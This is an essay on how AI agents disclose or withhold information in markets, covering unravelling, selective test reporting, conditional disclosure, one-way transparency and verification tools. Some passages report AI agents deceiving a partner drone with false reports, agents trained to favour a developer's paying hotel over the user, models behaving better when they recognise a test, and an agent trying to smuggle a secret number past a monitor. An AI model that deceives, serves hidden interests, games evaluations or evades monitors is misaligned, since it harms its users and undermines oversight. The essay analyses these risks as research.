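A gap in earnings isn't always a sign of exploitation either. In a game about a bar that is fun only when it isn't crowded, a lone Claude earned $7.36 more than the four Llamas. But the Llamas nearly always stayed home, which pays nothing, and they did the same when no Claude was there.

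### Why silence can reveal a secret

In 1981 Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may reveal hidden facts without anyone forcing them to. Suppose ten companies sell accounting agents, each with a different rating from 1 to 10. Each company has a certificate of its agent's rating, which it can hide but not forge. If they all hide their certificates, customers assume that each agent has the average rating of 5.5. The company with the 10 therefore shows its certificate. The average of the other nine is now 5, so the company with the 9 shows its certificate too. This continues until only the company with the 1 has nothing to gain from showing its certificate, and customers can infer its rating because it is the only one still hiding. Economists call this process unravelling.

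Unravelling can fail if certificates are expensive, or if customers don't know that companies have them or aren't suspicious when a company doesn't show one. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994, makers of low-fat salad dressings usually labelled them voluntarily, while makers of fatty ones often did not. The economist Alan Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell after the change, so many shoppers had apparently not been suspicious enough of unlabelled dressings. An AI agent could be suspicious of every missing label, which would make unravelling more likely.

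Sellers can also choose which tests to report. If an agent passes a safety test half the time, a developer who runs the test five times in private will get at least one pass 97 per cent of the time. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a party that publicly commits to one test but can privately run others and publish whichever results it likes. If the party could gain by picking among the results, and the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests it can run, the audience discounts its good news and the party does worse than if it could run only the test it announced. Tests of AI agents are easy to repeat because the agents can be copied, so honest developers may have to prove how many tests they ran.

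### Buyers who would rather not be known

The companies in Milgrom's model all want customers to think highly of them, but a buyer doesn't want the seller to know how much it would pay. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) also studies parties that can benefit from withholding some of the facts they could prove. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers cases in which a party that revealed everything would get no more than its outside option.

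Suppose the data file now costs the seller nothing to supply. A seller who knows nothing about the buyer asks for 50 cents and earns 25 cents on average, while the buyer gains 12.5 cents on average. Now suppose that buyers who value the file at less than 50 cents can prove it. They do, and the seller asks them for 25 cents and everyone else for 50. The seller's average gain rises to about 31 cents and the buyer's to about 16. But if buyers had to prove their exact values, the seller would charge each of them that amount and they would gain nothing.

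A partial proof can therefore help both sides, while a complete one helps only the seller. The proof has to be about what the file is worth to the buyer, not about the agent's spending limit, because a buyer who values the file highly could also give its agent a low limit.

The ability to prove things can also hurt the party that has it. If the seller assumes that any buyer who stays silent values the file at a full dollar, buyers can get a lower price only by proving their values. They would have been better off if proof were impossible. *From Design to Disclosure* similarly concludes that in some equilibria the informed party does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

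### Revealing a secret on conditions

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. A buyer can't tell what a secret method is worth until she has seen it, and once she has seen it, she no longer needs to pay.

AI agents might be able to solve this problem. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theory of programs that read each other's code to agents with private information. In its model, an agent can promise to reveal what it knows only if the other side has made a suitable promise. For example, a seller's program could show its method only to a buyer's program that will pay $50 if the method works and otherwise delete everything it has seen. A human buyer could sign a similar contract, but she couldn't make herself forget the method.

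DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such promises let the agents capture every available gain without a mediator. They also describe programs that come very close to achieving this. Their result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns parties that can't prove their values and costs. Two agents trading the original data file could each agree to reveal its amount if the other did, and then split any gain equally. Each side's average share of the possible gain would rise from 42 to 50 per cent.

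Some buyers would still prefer secrecy. One who values the file at the full dollar can expect 25 cents from the equal split, but about 28 cents from writing down a price in secret. The seller's program could get these buyers to disclose by refusing to deal with anyone who won't, provided they believe it would give up the sale.

Efficient outcomes of this kind may be unfair. The seller's program could require 90 per cent of the gain, and a buyer with no alternative might accept. The agents also need some way to prove their private information and to confirm which programs they are dealing with.

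### When only the strong can read the weak

Transparency may go only one way, with companies able to see agents' finances but not the reverse. Suppose an independent agent earns $20 an hour on rented computing power. If the company that owns the machines can't see the agent's earnings, it might charge everyone $12, which leaves the agent with $8. If it can read the agent's accounts, it can charge the agent $19.99. An agent that could move to another provider at $12 would avoid that price, even if the company could read its accounts.

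If a shopper's agent runs on the retailer's servers, the retailer may be able to see an instruction such as "pay up to $80". The shopper would then lose money just as the buyer of the data file does when the seller sees its value.

Because AI models can be copied, strong parties have another way to learn about weak ones. A large retailer can rent the model that its customers use and run ten thousand practice negotiations against it, without reading any customer's files. It might find that the model accepts the first price it can afford or favours whoever makes the first offer, weaknesses that earlier experiments found in several models. Human negotiators could never practise on an exact copy of the other side. Customers can't do the same to the retailer if it keeps its own model private, but their agents' developer could practise on their behalf or make the agents less predictable.

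Information about the other side is less useful to the weaker party. An agent that could read the company's accounts would know exactly how much profit the company made from it, but would still have to pay if there were no other provider. Information helps a party most when that party can also set the price or refuse the deal.

### Agents that serve somebody else

A person who can't judge a deal herself depends on her agent's loyalty. Estate agents are a well-documented human example. The agent may personally get only about $150 of an extra $10,000 on the sale price, so a quick sale is often worth more to the agent than a good price. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in 2008 that estate agents left their own houses on the market about ten days longer than their clients' houses, and sold them for nearly 4 per cent more.

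Developers may take a commission even though their AI agents don't need one. Suppose a traveller values a room at one hotel at $30 more than its price, and a room at another at $25 more. If the second hotel pays the developer $10 for each booking, the developer earns more by training the agent to recommend it. The traveller loses $5 and will probably never find out. People in Project Deal barely noticed that they had a weaker agent, so they would be even less likely to notice a slightly disloyal one.

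Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that even a minor conflict of interest can matter. Two exploring drones chose squares on a grid, each worth between −1 and 2 points. Only the first drone could see the map, and it told the second what the squares were worth. Both had to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Across eight runs, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports were false.

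In one round, the first drone described a square worth 2 points as worth 0, and a square worth 1 point as worth 2. The second drone went to the square worth 1, and the first took the one worth 2. The team would also have scored 3 points if they had swapped squares, so the false reports didn't lower its score. The researchers count every false report as deception, though some may have been mistakes. In the same run, the first drone described a hazard worth −1 as worth 1 point, which would have lowered the team's score if its partner had gone there.

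### What verification tools could change

Technology can help parties check facts and actions they can't see. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A shopper's agent could use one to prove that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its balance. Some chips can also sign a record of which program they ran, so a customer can check that she got the model she paid for.

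An agent's intentions are harder to verify than its identity. A signed record would show which model negotiated for the traveller, but not what its training taught it to prefer. Researchers can test copies of the model in staged situations, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Payments to the developer are easier to check. A law could require developers to disclose commissions, and travellers could then avoid agents with a reason to be disloyal.

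Monitoring what agents say to each other may also help. In ten runs of another test by Huang and colleagues, one agent tried to pass a secret number to another while a monitor blocked any message that seemed to contain one. The agent never succeeded. But the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had not agreed on a code beforehand, so stronger agents might get the number through.

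The benefits of these tools depend on who can use them, and for what. Sellers of good agents would gain, because they could prove their agents' quality to buyers. Cartels might gain too, since a tool that verifies prices would expose a member's secret discounts. Weak parties would gain most from tools that let them prove one thing and keep the rest private.

Once an AI agent can open all its records, a platform may demand that it do so and treat any refusal as a sign that it has something to hide. The law has sometimes prevented this among people. Since 2008, the United States has barred health insurers from using genetic tests to set premiums, so people with good results can't get a discount by showing them, and nobody is penalized for keeping theirs private. A similar law could forbid companies to read the files of the agents they host. It would need its own verification tools, because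 a customer can't see whether the company that runs her agent is reading its files.
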